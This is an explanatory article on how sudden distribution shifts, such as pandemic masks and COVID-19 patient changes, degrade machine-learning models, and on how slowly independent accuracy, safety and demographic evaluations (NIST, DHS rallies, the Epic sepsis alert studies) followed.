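# AI Models Retrained After Sudden Distribution Shifts, and Whether Safety Evaluations Keep Up

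## What a sudden shift does to a model and to its test results

Developers build a machine-learning model by giving a computer program past cases, such as photographs with names attached or patient records with known outcomes, and adjusting it until its outputs match the right answers. Before release, they test it on cases they held back and publish the share it gets right as its accuracy. Relying on that figure means assuming that later cases will resemble the held-back ones, and sometimes they don't. Distribution shift is a change in the distribution of cases, meaning which kinds turn up and how often, between the data used to build or test a model and the data it now receives.

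Some distribution shifts build up over years, and others arrive within days. In 2020, people began wearing masks in front of face-recognition cameras, and lockdowns emptied the roads whose traffic other models predicted. New slang and breaking news cause smaller disruptions for language models. Routine administrative decisions can also cause shifts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, lists causes in hospitals that range from new scanners to new billing incentives. The letter's supplement describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. The model's accuracy dropped suddenly when the record software changed from CareVue to MetaVision, which stored even identical measurements slightly differently. Researchers then changed the data input so that the model worked with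 both products.

That repair is a form of adaptation, meaning any change that makes a system work on the new data, such as retraining it, reweighting its training data, moving a decision threshold, or adding web search. Adaptation often takes only days or weeks. But the evidence that the system was accurate and safe came from tests on the old data, so somebody has to redo those tests as well.

### What a test result certifies

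Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 test cases right. Nobody needs a model for those thousand cases, since the testers already had the answers. The 90% is useful as an estimate of how the model does on other cases from the same source. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide to language-model tests from the AI company Anthropic, spells the assumption out: the test questions are a random draw from an unseen, infinite "super-population" of questions, and the score estimates the average over that population. When each answer scores 0 or 1, the standard error (roughly, how far the score would wander from one random draw to the next) is

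√( s(1 − s) / n )

where s is the observed score and n the number of questions. For 900 out of 1,000 this comes to just under one percentage point, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to 92%. With 100,000 cases from the same source it would run from 89.8% to 90.2%. Nothing in the formula concerns any other source, however large n gets. The day after the inputs change, that very narrow interval may sit around the wrong number.

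*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates two quantities that testers often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the test's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions, and it carries more uncertainty. According to NIST's *New Report*, the notice that introduced the guide, two language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Even generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the test, and a sudden event can produce very different ones.

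A model's score can fall a lot when the source of the test data changes, even when people try to keep the data similar. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet? (2019)* describes an attempt to rebuild the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by following the original method as closely as possible. Existing models lost 11% to 14% in accuracy on the new pictures. Their ranking barely changed, so the test could still help people choose between models.

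That reassurance may not hold for a bigger change. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) uses data from two mines to compare the usual random split of a dataset into training and test cases with tests on devices, people and periods absent from the training data. The random split overstated performance in deployment by up to 0.41, and its ranking of models did not predict their ranking in deployment. In *Statistical Machine Learning for Medicinal Plant Leaves Classification* (2026), programs that classify leaves scored 71% to 98% when the training and test leaves came from the same dataset, but 23% to 50% when they came from datasets that different people had collected.

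For these reasons, *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats the conditions of a test as part of the claim. Its main example is automated driving, where a crash rate belongs to particular roads, weather and traffic, and extending it further takes more evidence. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) uses the term external validity for the same requirement. The evidence has to extend to the people, circumstances and time periods in which an institution will use the system. After a sudden shift, the evidence no longer extends to the current time period, so a test result may be out of date even if the hospital or app is the same as last month.

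### Three kinds of shift

Write x for the input and y for the right answer. The probability of meeting a particular pair splits in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

The standard names for shifts depend on which of these factors changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while the relation between an input and its right answer, p(y | x), stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a program trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons. The right answer for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the program was trained only on photographs.

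In label shift, the share of cases in each class, p(y), changes, while the cases within each class look the same as before. Flu causes much the same cough in January as in July, but far more of the people coughing in January have flu. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) lists several other names for label shift, including "prior probability shift", "target shift" and "global drift".

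In concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes. The textbook's example is the names of soft drinks in the United States, where a customer who asks for a "coke" wants a Coca-Cola in one region and may want any fizzy drink in another. An administrative change can cause a sudden concept shift. When American medicine moved from one set of diagnostic codes (ICD-9) to the next (ICD-10), the labels changed even though the patients were the same. One in six diagnostic categories abruptly changed in frequency by more than 20%, according to an analysis of insurance claims from over 18 million adults that Finlayson and colleagues cite.

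In practice, the kinds of shift differ in how much developers can do without fresh labels, meaning correct answers collected for data that arrived after the shift. If developers can safely assume pure covariate or label shift, they can often correct for it by reweighting the old data. They can't do this for concept shift. In the textbook's example, everyone starts to call cats "dogs" and dogs "cats" while the pictures stay exactly as they were, so a monitor that watches only the inputs would detect nothing. According to the textbook, such extreme changes are rare and most tasks drift slowly, but this is less reassuring when the cause is a sudden event.

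Real shifts are usually mixtures. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) treats a loss of accuracy as the joint effect of all three kinds, and points out that nobody can measure their true sizes from a finite sample. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) repeats a popular scheme with a fourth category, "other shift", for anything that fits none of the three. The names are therefore more useful as a list of things to check than as a diagnosis. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating an automatic shift detector's alerts as a trigger for reassessment, and warns that the detector can raise false alarms or miss subtle changes.

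### How a shift moves a headline figure

Suppose a hospital with 1,000 patients uses a program that warns nurses of a dangerous infection. The program's sensitivity, the share of infected patients for whom the alarm goes off, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of uninfected patients for whom the alarm stays silent, is 90%. Prevalence, the share of patients who have the infection, is 5%. So 50 patients are infected, and the alarm goes off for 40 of them. It also goes off for 95 of the 950 uninfected patients. About 30% of the alarms (40 of 135) are therefore correct.

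If prevalence rises to 20% and nothing else changes, which is pure label shift, the alarm catches 160 of 200 infected patients and goes off wrongly for 80 of the 800 others, so about 67% of alarms are right. The program is exactly as good as before at telling the two groups apart, and it now misses 40 infected patients, up from 10. A hospital that tracked only the share of correct alarms would conclude that its alarm had become more than twice as good.

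Finally, suppose specificity also falls to 75%, because many uninfected patients now have a fever from another illness. False alarms rise to 200, and about 44% of all alarms are correct.

| Per 1,000 patients | Right alarms | False alarms | Missed infections | Share of alarms that are right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence 5%, specificity 90% | 40 | 95 | 10 | 30% | 89.5% |
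| Prevalence 20%, specificity 90% | 160 | 80 | 40 | 67% | 88.0% |
| Prevalence 20%, specificity 75% | 160 | 200 | 40 | 44% | 76.0% |

In the bottom row, the share of alarms that are correct has risen from 30% before the shift to 44%. But an uninfected patient is now two and a half times as likely to set off an alarm, nurses answer 360 alarms instead of 135, and overall accuracy has dropped by more than 13 points. Whether the results look like an improvement or a decline therefore depends on which figure is emphasized.

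Medical statisticians disagree a little about how realistic the fall in specificity is. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as stable, while conceding that they can vary in practice. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, give the variation more weight, reporting that a test from a high-prevalence population typically shows lower sensitivity and higher specificity in a low-prevalence one. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* offers a mechanism, since specificity depends on which other conditions are present in people without the target disease. The second view looks safer for a sudden shift, because a new epidemic changes which other conditions those people have.

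A change in the mix of cases can also lower a model's score without making the model worse at its task. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* follows a system from development into a working hospital, where its F1 score, an average of sensitivity and the share of alarms that are right, fell from 0.831 to 0.653. Abnormal X-rays made up 48.4% of the training data but only 27.9% of the test cases at the hospital. If sensitivity and specificity were equal, and the earlier score came from data with the same share of abnormal cases as the training data, this change alone would lower the F1 score to about 0.74. That would account for roughly half of the drop, with no loss in the system's ability to read an X-ray. Possible explanations in the paper for the rest include different scanners and the extra clinical information that the hospital's radiologists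 had.

### How an average hides a group

Suppose a face-recognition app is 96.2% accurate for every group of users. Its accuracy collapses after a sudden shift, and the developers retrain the model. It is then 98% accurate for 90% of users and 80% accurate for the other 10%. The average is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 80 = 96.2%, the same as before the shift, so a chart of average accuracy would show a full recovery. But the smaller group's error rate has risen from 3.8% to 20%, and that group now experiences more than half of all the errors.

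Subgroup error, the error rate for one group of people or cases, can therefore rise while the average stays the same. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, found something close to this in real data, although their shift was between places rather than a sudden event. They trained a model on census data from Nebraska to predict who had public health insurance, then applied it to Louisiana, where its accuracy fell by 13.7% on average. Retraining the model for everyone raised its overall AUC from 69.2 to 73.0, but the retrained model's AUC for one subgroup was 41.8. (AUC is the chance, in percent, that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 50.)

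The 95% interval for that number runs from 24.6 to 59.2, and the number comes from a search for badly served subgroups, so chance may partly explain why this one was found. Still, even the top of the interval is far below the overall score. An update aimed at the people and variables that had caused the original drop did better, scoring 74.8 overall and 66.4 in the same subgroup, though the subgroup's interval was again very wide.

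Partial retraining shows a similar pattern. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) studies a fix that takes little compute, in which developers retrain only the final layer of a neural network. Across four standard datasets, average accuracy barely changed between training set-ups, but accuracy for the worst-off group varied substantially, so the average alone gave almost no reason to prefer one set-up to another.

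### Four dates and two lags

Accuracy and safety need separate entries in any record of a shift, because average accuracy measures none of the harms that a safety evaluation tests for. These include wrong acceptances (such as a face scanner letting a stranger in), unequal errors between groups, and harmful behaviour.

Four dates describe a case: the shift, the release of an adapted system, the first independent accuracy test on the new data (one run by someone other than the developer), and the first safety test on that data. Adaptation lag is the time from the shift to the release of the adapted system. Evaluation lag is the time from the shift to the first published test on the new data, measured separately for accuracy and safety. If a shift came on 1 March, an adapted system on 1 April and an independent accuracy test on 1 July, the adaptation lag would be one month and the evaluation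 lag for accuracy would be four months. If no safety test had been published, the evaluation lag for safety would still be increasing.

The dates are less clear in practice. A software switch happens on an exact day, but mask-wearing spread over weeks and at different times in different countries. Testers sometimes examine the old version of a system after the new one is out, so their result applies to the old version. A missing test date is weak evidence that no test was run, because developers run tests that they never publish. Whether a change obliges anyone to test again is partly a legal question that depends on the product and the country.

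Some cases have no adaptation date. The University of Michigan's hospital used a widely sold program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Finlayson and colleagues report that the hospital's AI committee switched it off in April 2020, because COVID-19 had changed the patients and the link between fever and bacterial sepsis so much that the program raised spurious alarms. Other operators leave a system unchanged because it still works well enough or because nobody has noticed a problem. Sometimes a test of the unchanged system comes first and gives developers a reason to adapt it. Adaptation therefore does not always come before evaluation, and the order has to be checked case by case.

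## Face recognition and pandemic masks

In February 2020, Quartz reported that people in China were struggling to enter their offices and apartment blocks, and to unlock or pay with their phones. Face-recognition systems compared whole faces, and nearly everyone outdoors now wore a mask. The change was close to a pure covariate shift, because a mask doesn't affect whether two photographs show the same person. Developers, and later the people who tested their products, could therefore keep using old photographs of people whose identities they already knew.

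### A product within a month

SenseTime, a large Chinese AI company, said on 6 February that its office-door software could identify masked employees by their eyes, eyebrows and the visible part of the nose. Hanwang Technology, a smaller Beijing firm, announced a similar feature on 15 February. Hanwang called its technology the first of its kind in China, which SenseTime's earlier statement makes doubtful. But Hanwang told reporters much more than SenseTime did about how it had built its system.

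According to Malaysiakini's *Even mask-wearers can be ID'd, China facial recognition firm says*, a reprint of a Reuters story, 20 Hanwang employees began work on a system to recognize masked faces in January, and the company started selling it after about a month. They built on ten years of earlier technology, a database of about 6 million unmasked faces and a much smaller one of masked faces. About 200 clients in Beijing, including the police, were soon using the system. Huang Lei, a Hanwang vice president, said it recognized about 95% of people with masks and 99.5% without. He conceded that a mask combined with sunglasses made recognition "tough".

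According to a press account quoted in *Facial Recognition for People Wearing Masks* (Schneier, 2020), Hanwang's software estimates what each stored face would look like under a mask. It can then compare a masked visitor with that estimate, so the unmasked photographs were useful even for people who had never been photographed in a mask.

The 95% figure came from Hanwang's own laboratory tests. Identity Week's summary of a Financial Times interview adds the company's claim that accuracy was even higher in real use, because the cameras take more pictures if the first attempt fails. These accounts omit how many people were tested and how often the system mistook one person for another. The missing error rate is the more serious gap, because a system that accepted everyone would also recognize 100% of the staff. Taking more pictures doesn't solve this, because it also gives a stranger more chances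 to be accepted. Even if the figures are accurate, a drop from 99.5% to 95% means ten times as many failures, 50 per 1,000 people instead of 5.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

In one-to-one matching, a system checks a claim about who somebody is. A passport gate compares a traveller's face with the passport photograph, and a phone compares the face in front of it with its owner's. The software turns each photograph into a template, a set of numbers describing the face, and computes a similarity score for the two templates. If the score reaches a threshold, T, the system treats the photographs as showing the same person. (In one-to-many matching, which police use to find a suspect, the system searches a whole database for a face.)

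A system can make two kinds of mistake here. It can reject the right person, which is a false non-match, or accept the wrong one, which is a false match. NIST's mask reports define the two rates as follows:

FNMR(T) = 1 − (1/N) · Σ H(uᵢ − T)

FMR(T) = (1/N) · Σ H(vᵢ − T)

The u's are the scores of genuine pairs, which show the same person, the v's are the scores of impostor pairs, which show different people, and N is the number of pairs in each case. H equals 1 if the score is at or above the threshold and 0 if it is below. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is therefore the share of genuine pairs that score below the threshold, and the false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor pairs that score at or above it.

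Raising the threshold T lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate, so either rate means little without the other. Most operators choose a threshold once and keep it. If a change in the photographs then raises or lowers the scores, both error rates change even if the software stays the same. When face recognition controls a door or a border, the false match rate is the more obvious safety measure because it measures how often the system accepts the wrong person.

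### The July 2020 test of older algorithms

NIST runs a free, standing test of face-recognition algorithms, open to any developer. In spring 2020 it already had dozens of algorithms and millions of photographs, and needed only masked faces to test the effect of masks. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) used software to draw masks on the photographs.

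*Evaluation of Face Recognition Accuracy for Subjects Potentially Wearing Face Masks* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020), a set of conference slides, shows how the team simulated masks. The team used about 1 million portraits from applications for US immigration benefits and 5.2 million webcam pictures of travellers entering the country. An open-source program located 68 points on each webcam face, and the team's software used some of them to draw a solid shape over the nose and mouth. The nine variants differed in shape, colour and how far up the nose they reached. The portraits stayed unmasked, as they would if a masked traveller presented an ordinary passport.

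The team tested 89 algorithms that developers had submitted between April 2019 and mid-March 2020 without expecting NIST to test them on masked faces. For each algorithm, the team set the threshold so that 1 in 100,000 impostor pairs would pass when neither photograph had a mask. The test had 200 million impostor pairs, so this rate gives about 2,000 false matches, enough to measure it well.

At that setting, the best algorithms wrongly rejected about 0.3% of genuine pairs without masks and about 5% with the masks that covered most of the face. Over the 3.2 million genuine pairs in the test, that is roughly 10,000 rejections without masks and 160,000 with them. Ngan and colleagues considered 5% notably low, given that the mask hid around 70% of the face. Many other algorithms that had rejected fewer than 1% of unmasked faces now rejected between 20% and 50%. The team warned that a second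 try might not help these users. People can correct a bad pose or bad lighting, but an algorithm that cannot handle masks will probably fail again. The same objection applies to Hanwang's claim about repeated photographs.

False matches became slightly rarer, usually by less than a factor of two. In its announcement of 27 July 2020, NIST took this to mean that masks did "not undermine this aspect of security". That was fair for the set-up the team tested, in which only the new photograph had a mask. The team knew of no earlier test of masks that was large, independent and public. So July 2020 is the best available date for both the first independent accuracy test and the first safety test for false matches, a little over four months after the mid-March cut-off.

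### The November 2020 test of newer algorithms

NIST had told developers about the masked photographs before the first test began and invited them to submit algorithms that could handle masks. On 30 November, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) reported results for 65 newer algorithms, bringing the total to 152. The new tests used the same 6.2 million photographs and added red and white masks.

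| | Older algorithms (July report) | Newer algorithms (November report) |
|---|---|---|
| False non-match rate on masked photos for many algorithms that do well without masks | 20–50% | 10–40% |
| Increase in the median algorithm's rate, mask below the nose | about 10 times | about 6 times |
| Increase, mask at the usual height | about 25 times | about 20 times |
| Increase, mask near the eyes | about 36 times | about 30 times |
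| Wide masks compared with round ones | about 2 times as many errors | about 1.5 times as many |

The median false non-match rate on masked faces was around 25% lower for the newer algorithms than for the older ones. A drop of that size would reduce a 40% rejection rate to 30%, which is still too high to be usable at a busy gate. The two groups of algorithms also came from partly different sets of developers, so the comparison doesn't show that a typical product improved by a quarter. NIST did not know which algorithms were designed with masks in mind or which were in commercial use.

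Some individual developers made much larger gains. Idemia's October 2019 submission rejected 65% of genuine travellers wearing an ordinary light-blue mask. Its July 2020 submission rejected 5.4% and was also better on unmasked faces. This is good evidence that a company could adapt within about four months of the mid-March cut-off, although submission to NIST is not the same as release to customers.

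The best result came from an algorithm that had not been adapted to the pandemic. NIST's *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces*, the announcement of the second report, put the best error rates at 2.4% to 5%. The 2.4% belonged to an algorithm that the company Deepglint had submitted on 15 November 2019, before COVID-19 was known. Biometric Update's *NIST face biometrics accuracy update shows same top vendors* had already reported in October that the top two algorithms on masked faces both dated from 2019. A buyer who chose the newest product, assuming it would handle masks better, could easily have ended up with a worse one.

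These results include neither of the Chinese products announced in February 2020. Hanwang has no algorithm on the November list, and SenseTime's entry dates from June 2019. The test therefore provides no independent support for Hanwang's 95% figure, although the product had been on sale for about nine months by November.

### When both photographs show a mask

For the second report, the team also drew masks on the stored portraits. This imitates an airport that photographs a masked passenger at check-in and compares that picture with the passenger, still masked, at later gates. The same situation arises when a phone owner registers a new face picture with a mask on.

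When both photographs showed masked faces and the threshold stayed the same, many algorithms rejected fewer genuine users than when only the new photograph showed a mask. But most of them also produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches. A plausible explanation is that masks make any two faces look more alike, which raises the similarity scores of both genuine and impostor pairs.

Suppose a system starts with a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 100,000, and 100 strangers each try once to unlock the same phone. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − (1 − FMR)¹⁰⁰.

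| | False match rate | False matches per million impostor attempts | Chance that one of 100 strangers gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored photo without a mask | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Both photos masked, 10 times the rate | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Both photos masked, 100 times the rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.5% |

An operator would have trouble noticing this, because fewer users are now being rejected and complaining, and an impostor who gets through has no reason to report it. Raising the threshold would bring the false match rate back down to 1 in 100,000, but the system would then reject more genuine users. To set the new threshold, the operator would also need a large set of impostor pairs in masks.

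Two algorithms, Idemia's July 2020 version and one that the company Pensees submitted in August 2020, avoided the problem. Their false match rates stayed about the same for every combination of masked and unmasked photographs. Ngan and colleagues outline how a developer might achieve this. The software would first check each photograph for a mask. It would store two templates for an unmasked face, one of the whole face and one of the area around the eyes, but only the eye template for a masked face. It would then compare whole faces when both photographs are unmasked, and eye areas in every other case.

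In July, NIST reported that masks slightly reduced false matches. That remained its published result for three months, until Ngan and colleagues showed an increase in false matches in their slides on 27 October. The full report followed a month later. The July report had stated plainly that only one of the two photographs being compared was masked, but a reader of the announcement could easily have missed how much the result depended on that.

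### The demographic results that NIST postponed

An average error rate can hide a higher rate for one group, and neither NIST report broke its results down by race, sex or age. In both reports, NIST postponed that analysis until developers had submitted more capable algorithms for masked faces.

NIST does not appear to have published those results since. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, an overview page last updated in March 2025, lists the November 2020 report as the latest on masks, and the demographic study it describes predates the pandemic. The page also does not list a third mask report, on one-to-many searches, that was due in early 2021. The page may be out of date, but if the reports never appeared, NIST also has not published a separate test of masked recognition for police use, one of the first uses Hanwang sold.

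A lack of capable algorithms can hardly explain the whole delay. Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects* (2023), a vendor's summary of NIST's continuing test, reports 263 submissions by December 2023. The best failed on 0.60% of masked comparisons, though the test still used digital masks.

### Real masks and real cameras

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), a major user of face recognition, had supplied the photographs for NIST's test and also ran its own test. Every year it invites companies to a "rally" at a facility in Maryland, where volunteers walk up to working camera systems as they would at an airport. The 2020 rally was going to focus on families and other small groups, but the organizers switched to masks after the pandemic began. Vendors had only about two months to adjust their products, according to Defense Daily.

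The rally took place over three weeks in late September and early October 2020, with 582 volunteers. They used each of six camera systems with and without their own masks. The organizers then ran the pictures through ten matching algorithms, which gave 60 combinations of camera system and algorithm, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DHS finds facial recognition tech in COVID-19 mask wearers up to 96%*.

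DHS released the first overall results on 4 January 2021. Without masks, the median combination identified about 93% of volunteers, and the best about 100%. With masks, the median fell to about 77% and the best to 96%, as Biometric Update reported. These figures aren't directly comparable with NIST's, because DHS counted a person as a failure if the camera never took a usable picture, whereas NIST tested algorithms on existing pictures.

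The pattern was still similar: a few systems coped well, but the typical one did badly. Arun Vemury, who directs the biometrics centre at DHS, had also worried that systems good at masked faces might have become worse at unmasked ones. In an interview for Nextgov's *DHS Works to Improve Biometric Scanning of Masked Faces* (2020), he said that early results did not show this.

### Results by race and skin tone

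The results by race came out in August 2021, about ten months after volunteer testing ended. Yevgeniy Sirotin, the test facility's technical director, presented them at a conference, and AFCEA's *DHS Testing Shows Masks Complicate Racial Picture on Facial Recognition* (2021) reported the talk. DHS had set a minimum standard of 95% success in both taking and matching a picture. Without masks, 32 of the 60 combinations met it for white volunteers and 22 met it for Black volunteers. With masks, no combination met it for Black volunteers, but the best ones still did for white volunteers and other racial groups.

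So the best system's overall score of 96%, which DHS published in January, was above the department's standard, but its score for one group was below it. Anyone who used the January figures to choose an airport system could not have known this for seven months.

The size of the shortfall is less clear, because "below 95%" could mean 94% or 80%, and AFCEA's account gives neither the rates nor the number of Black volunteers. If there were 150 of them, for example, and a system's true success rate was 95%, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 3.5 points either way, so chance could easily put one system just below 95%. Chance is a weaker explanation for all 60 combinations falling short, but they shared the same volunteers and often the same cameras, so they aren't 60 independent pieces of evidence.

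Sirotin's explanation makes it more likely that the effect is real. Part of the gap arose before any matching, because cameras more often failed to photograph masked Black volunteers. A camera's software has to detect a face before it takes the picture, and a bright white mask against darker skin disrupts the contrast the software relies on.

Because errors in 2020 had seemed to fall unevenly across groups, DHS planned from the start to break down the results of its next rally by group. The rally, held in autumn 2021, tested 50 combinations of camera and algorithm on 601 volunteers. The results were public by 3 May 2022. Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains* (2022) reported that the systems identified, on average, 95% of people without masks and 86% of people with them. The 86% appears to be a clear improvement on the previous year's 77%, although the 86%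 is an average across systems and the 77% is a median.

This time the breakdown was by skin tone. Systems correctly matched 93% of people with darker skin and 97% of people with lighter skin, and the best system made no errors on darker-skinned volunteers. Biometric Update does not specify whether the two percentages are for masked faces, but they are probably for bare ones. If everyone belongs to one of the two groups, the overall rate must lie between 93% and 97%, which fits the 95% for bare faces but not the 86% for masked ones. The four-point gap therefore probably does not show that the masked gap of 2020 had nearly closed.

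Later work gives a better idea of the cause. In *Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition system design*, Vemury and Sirotin (2022) measured skin colour with an instrument placed on each temple rather than from photographs. Skin tone affected matching scores in 85 of the 158 system combinations they examined across the rallies, and it predicted the scores better than race did. The systems also failed to take a picture more often when people had darker skin. They suggest that badly exposed pictures may also cause some of the effect on matching, in which case a better algorithm alone would not remove it.

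### How much time the digital masks saved

Counting from mid-March 2020, the date NIST used to separate older algorithms from newer ones, the results reached the public in this order:

| Test | Date of the test or of the algorithms | Results public | Months after mid-March 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, older algorithms, one photo masked | Submitted up to mid-March 2020 | 27 July 2020 | 4 |
| NIST, newer algorithms, one or both photos masked | Submitted mid-March to early November 2020 | 30 November 2020 (first shown 27 October) | 8 |
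| DHS 2020 rally, overall | September–October 2020 | 4 January 2021 | 10 |
| DHS 2020 rally, by race | September–October 2020 | August 2021 | 17 |
| DHS 2021 rally, by skin tone | Autumn 2021 | By 3 May 2022 | At most 26 |

The wait was about two months longer for Chinese users, because masks became common in China in January. Still, the public got an independent answer from digital masks more than five months before the first full results with real ones. The type of shift made this possible, because drawing a mask on a traveller's photograph doesn't change who the traveller is. All 6.2 million photographs kept their correct labels, so NIST needed no new ones. Vemury called the NIST study a "first order test", quick and cheap because computers do all the work, and said of his own rally, "We don't have a building big enough to hold all of the systems".

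The size of NIST's test also made the security finding possible. The 582 volunteers at the 2020 rally form about 169,000 pairs. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, fewer than two of those pairs would produce a false match, far too few to measure the rate or compare algorithms. NIST's 200 million impostor pairs would produce about 2,000. A tenfold rise from a rate that low would be easy to miss with a few hundred volunteers, however realistic their masks were.

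Unlike the drawn masks, real masks have folds, patterns and loops, and mass-produced ones fit some faces badly. A dark mask can make a camera brighten the whole picture until the area around the eyes is overexposed, and a white one can do the reverse. Some cameras may not focus on a masked face at all. Ngan and colleagues listed all these problems in July 2020, months before the DHS results showed how much cameras mattered. In the 2021 rally, three quarters of all errors occurred while the system was taking the picture. NIST had drawn its masks on existing pictures, so its test could not have caught such errors, including those that disproportionately affected Black volunteers.

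Tests can also overstate progress when testers and developers simulate masks in the same way. Hanwang had adapted its system by estimating how stored faces would look in masks, which is roughly what NIST did to test other companies' algorithms. NIST also published, in an appendix, exactly how it drew its masks. A developer could have trained on the same flat, well-fitting shapes between July and November, so part of the improvement in the second report might reflect skill at recognizing people behind NIST's drawn masks. The reports contain no evidence that this happened. The rise from 77% to 86% at the rallies, where volunteers wore their own masks, suggests that at least some of the progress was real.

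NIST advised operators to measure their own algorithm on their own pictures of people in actual masks. An airport could measure how often travellers were wrongly rejected within weeks, because it would have plenty of cases by then. To measure false matches, it would need far more pairs of people than a short trial provides, and to measure differences between groups, it would need to know each volunteer's group.

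## Hospital alarms and diagnostic models during COVID-19

NIST could test face recognition on masked faces within months because drawing a mask on an old photograph did not change whose face it showed. Hospitals could not test their warning systems in a similar way, because nobody could add COVID-19 to the records of earlier patients. They could check predictions for new patients only after days or weeks, once doctors knew who had become seriously ill and why. Until then, hospitals had to decide whether to rely on systems that developers had built with data from other patients.

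### The sepsis alerts that Michigan paused

One of these systems was the sepsis alarm that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off in April 2020. Epic Systems, whose record software many American hospitals use, had released it as the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted it. The model rescores each patient every 15 minutes. According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the score is the percent chance, from 0 to 100, that a patient will develop sepsis within six hours. Michigan's threshold for an alert was 6, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6.

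The hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported getting far too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues later counted the alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's, for *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021). They applied a threshold of 6 everywhere, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and lined up the weeks by the first COVID-19 case. The last column below is a simple projection that applies the alert rate from three weeks before the first case to the number of patients in each later week.

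| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert | Alerts per day at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% | 953 |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% | 922 |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% | 806 |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% | 644 |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% | 622 |
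| 4 weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% | 607 |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% | 613 |

Three weeks after the first case, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients than before the pandemic. Those patients set off 1,363 alerts a day, compared with about 622 expected at the pre-pandemic rate. The share of patients with an alert generally rose at the larger hospitals and varied more at the smaller ones.

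Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so these counts do not show how many of the alerts were right. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left a sicker group of patients on the wards, but the cancellations can explain only part of the rise. If the 3,525 patients who disappeared from the count had never set off an alert, the remaining 6,634 would have produced all 953 of the earlier alerts, a rate of about 14%. The actual rate was 21%, so even on this extreme assumption more than half of the increase had another cause.

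That cause may still have been genuine illness. More than a quarter of the people in hospital with COVID-19 during the first wave died or had to move to intensive care, and even a perfectly accurate alarm would have gone off more often for such patients. The other possibility is a concept shift, meaning that the link between fever and bacterial sepsis changed. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* presents this shift as fact. Karandeep Singh, who heads Michigan's clinical AI committee, co-wrote both that letter and the 24-hospital study. The study, published four months later, presents a shift only as a possible cause of the increase. That caution seems right, since neither publication reports how many of the April alerts were false.

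Checking a sample of patient records would have helped, but reviewers would first have had to agree on what counts as a false alert. Severe COVID-19 can damage organs much as other kinds of sepsis do. An alert for such a patient might be correct under a broad definition of sepsis but still be of little use, because hospitals had designed many of their alert-response procedures for bacterial infections.

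### How accurate the model was before the pandemic

The Epic Sepsis Model had performed badly at Michigan even before COVID-19. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays there between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The model's AUC was 63 (random guessing scores 50). With a threshold of 6, it set off alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only 843 (about 12%) involved sepsis, and it missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%).

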